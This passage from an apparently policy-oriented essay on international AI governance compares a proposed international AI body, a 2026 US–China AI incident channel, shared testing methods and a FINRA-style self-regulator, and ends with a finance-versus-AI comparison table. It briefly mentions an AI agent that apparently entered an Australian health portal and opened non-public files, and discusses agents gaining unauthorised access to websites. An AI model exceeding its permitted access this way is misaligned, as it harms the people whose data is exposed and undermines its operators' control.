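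**Standards may reveal secrets.** National regulators would keep developers' technical details in their own countries, which limits what the organisation learns. But the organisation would need to understand the latest training methods to keep its thresholds up to date. A cluster just at the November chip rule's limit would pass 10^24 operations in about 39 days, so the 10^24 threshold now covers models well behind the frontier.

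The plan covers only civilian AI and excludes anything built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes.

Small countries could meet the standards more easily than these objections suggest, because the organisation would monitor developers for any government that asked. That would help a country that hosts a large data centre but has no AI specialists. Large companies might also benefit, since licensing can protect established firms from new competitors. Two of the plan's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, though the paper does not necessarily represent their employers' views.

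A club of allied countries could start sooner, and its members would trust each other with more information, but countries outside might regard its standards as illegitimate. Civil aviation offers some encouragement. In 1944, 52 governments took little more than a month to negotiate the convention that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, which worked without the Soviet Union until 1970. Trager and his co-authors hoped governments could agree on the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit, but more than three years later no such organisation exists.

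### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have tried a much smaller arrangement, consisting of a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced both on 25 September 2026, after Xi visited Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical apart from the American term "super intelligence". Each text refers to an agreement "to establish" the channel, and neither defines an incident.

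Before the summit, Trump had played down expectations, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

Experts disagree about what the channel should cover. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests sending an alert when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent entered a Chinese health portal and opened non-public files, as OpenAI's did in Australia, Triolo's test would require a call to Beijing, but Chan's probably would not.

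Triolo also notes that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The United States seems to be behind China in this. China already had such a requirement in 2025, while the American requirements come from states, and California does not have to forward its reports to the federal government. The federal government could therefore promise prompt warnings but learn of an incident from the news.

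Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

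The Shenzhen summit on 19 November did not visibly settle these points. According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that a human should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement concerns armed forces and does not add to the supervision of commercial developers. China's account of the meeting also promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

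There is no public report that the channel has started operating or that either government has used it. An alert may have been sent confidentially, and a few months without one would not prove that the channel had failed. But the channel is useful only if both governments are willing to respond. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said China had declined a call between the two countries' defence chiefs.

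Chinese officials have a particular reason for caution. If Beijing admitted that one of its models had caused serious damage, Washington could use the admission to justify another round of controls. Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue, and his department helped write the chip rule announced three days before the Shenzhen summit. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival depends on how both sides protect sensitive information.

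For now, the channel might remedy a practical gap, but only for the most serious incidents. It does not address arbitrage, because a Chinese company's training run in Malaysia is not an incident and neither government has promised to discuss its companies' plans to move.

### Common tests and a self-regulator

Exchanging testing methods, if the two governments do it, might eventually produce part of the missing standard. Methods are easier to share than results, because sharing a test for hacking ability need not reveal how any particular model performed. The governments would still need to be careful with the exact questions, since a developer that knows them can train its model to pass.

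Another proposal borrows directly from American finance. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wrote in August that laboratories and lawmakers had "rallied behind the idea of a FINRA for AI". FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that supervises brokers under the oversight of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its members fund it, and most brokers that deal with the public must join. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them.

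In AI, an industry-funded body could pay enough to hire people who understand frontier models, and it could change its tests faster than Congress can change a law. If membership were compulsory, it could also require every developer to report the same facts.

The small number of AI developers makes the activity easier to locate, but it would weaken a regulator modelled on FINRA. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. An AI body might depend on five or six companies for most of its income, and each would know that it could not easily be replaced. The body would therefore need much stronger government oversight than FINRA does, and a levy set by law would be safer than negotiated fees.

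An American self-regulator would not directly stop a developer from training abroad, but Congress could require any developer that sells to Americans or employs researchers in the United States to join. That would bring in most leading developers wherever they trained. The self-regulator would then have information worth sharing, and a foreign regulator could sign a memorandum of understanding with it. The law creating it would need to allow it to send that information abroad.

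### The six premises compared

| Premise | Finance | AI | Consequence for MoUs and board seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators can locate the activity and the company | Licensed firms, but trades can move in a day | Few developers, few chip suppliers and fixed data centres, but weights move in minutes | MoUs should cover data-centre and chip records; seats add little |
| Regulators hold comparable facts by compulsion | Regular reports in set formats, sometimes false | Good technical records, but uneven legal powers and no common tests | MoUs can develop tests but need new laws behind them; a seat provides board papers, not test data |
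| They share a standard | Basel capital rules, with national departures | None; thresholds measure training, not danger | MoUs can organise joint work on a standard; seats help while a zone is drafting its rules |
| Failure makes both sides candid | Often, until losses have to be divided | Mainly when the victim would notice anyway | MoUs should list events that require a warning; a director may hear too late or owe the company silence |
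| Exclusion is a credible threat | Strong against banks and small countries that need dollars | Strong against hubs that need chips, weak against the United States and increasingly China | Access to chips could reward hubs that sign MoUs or accept government-approved directors |
| Events allow time for request and reply | Yes for investigations, no for bank runs | Yes for relocation, no for fast incidents | MoUs and seats suit relocation and rule-making; incidents need automatic alerts |
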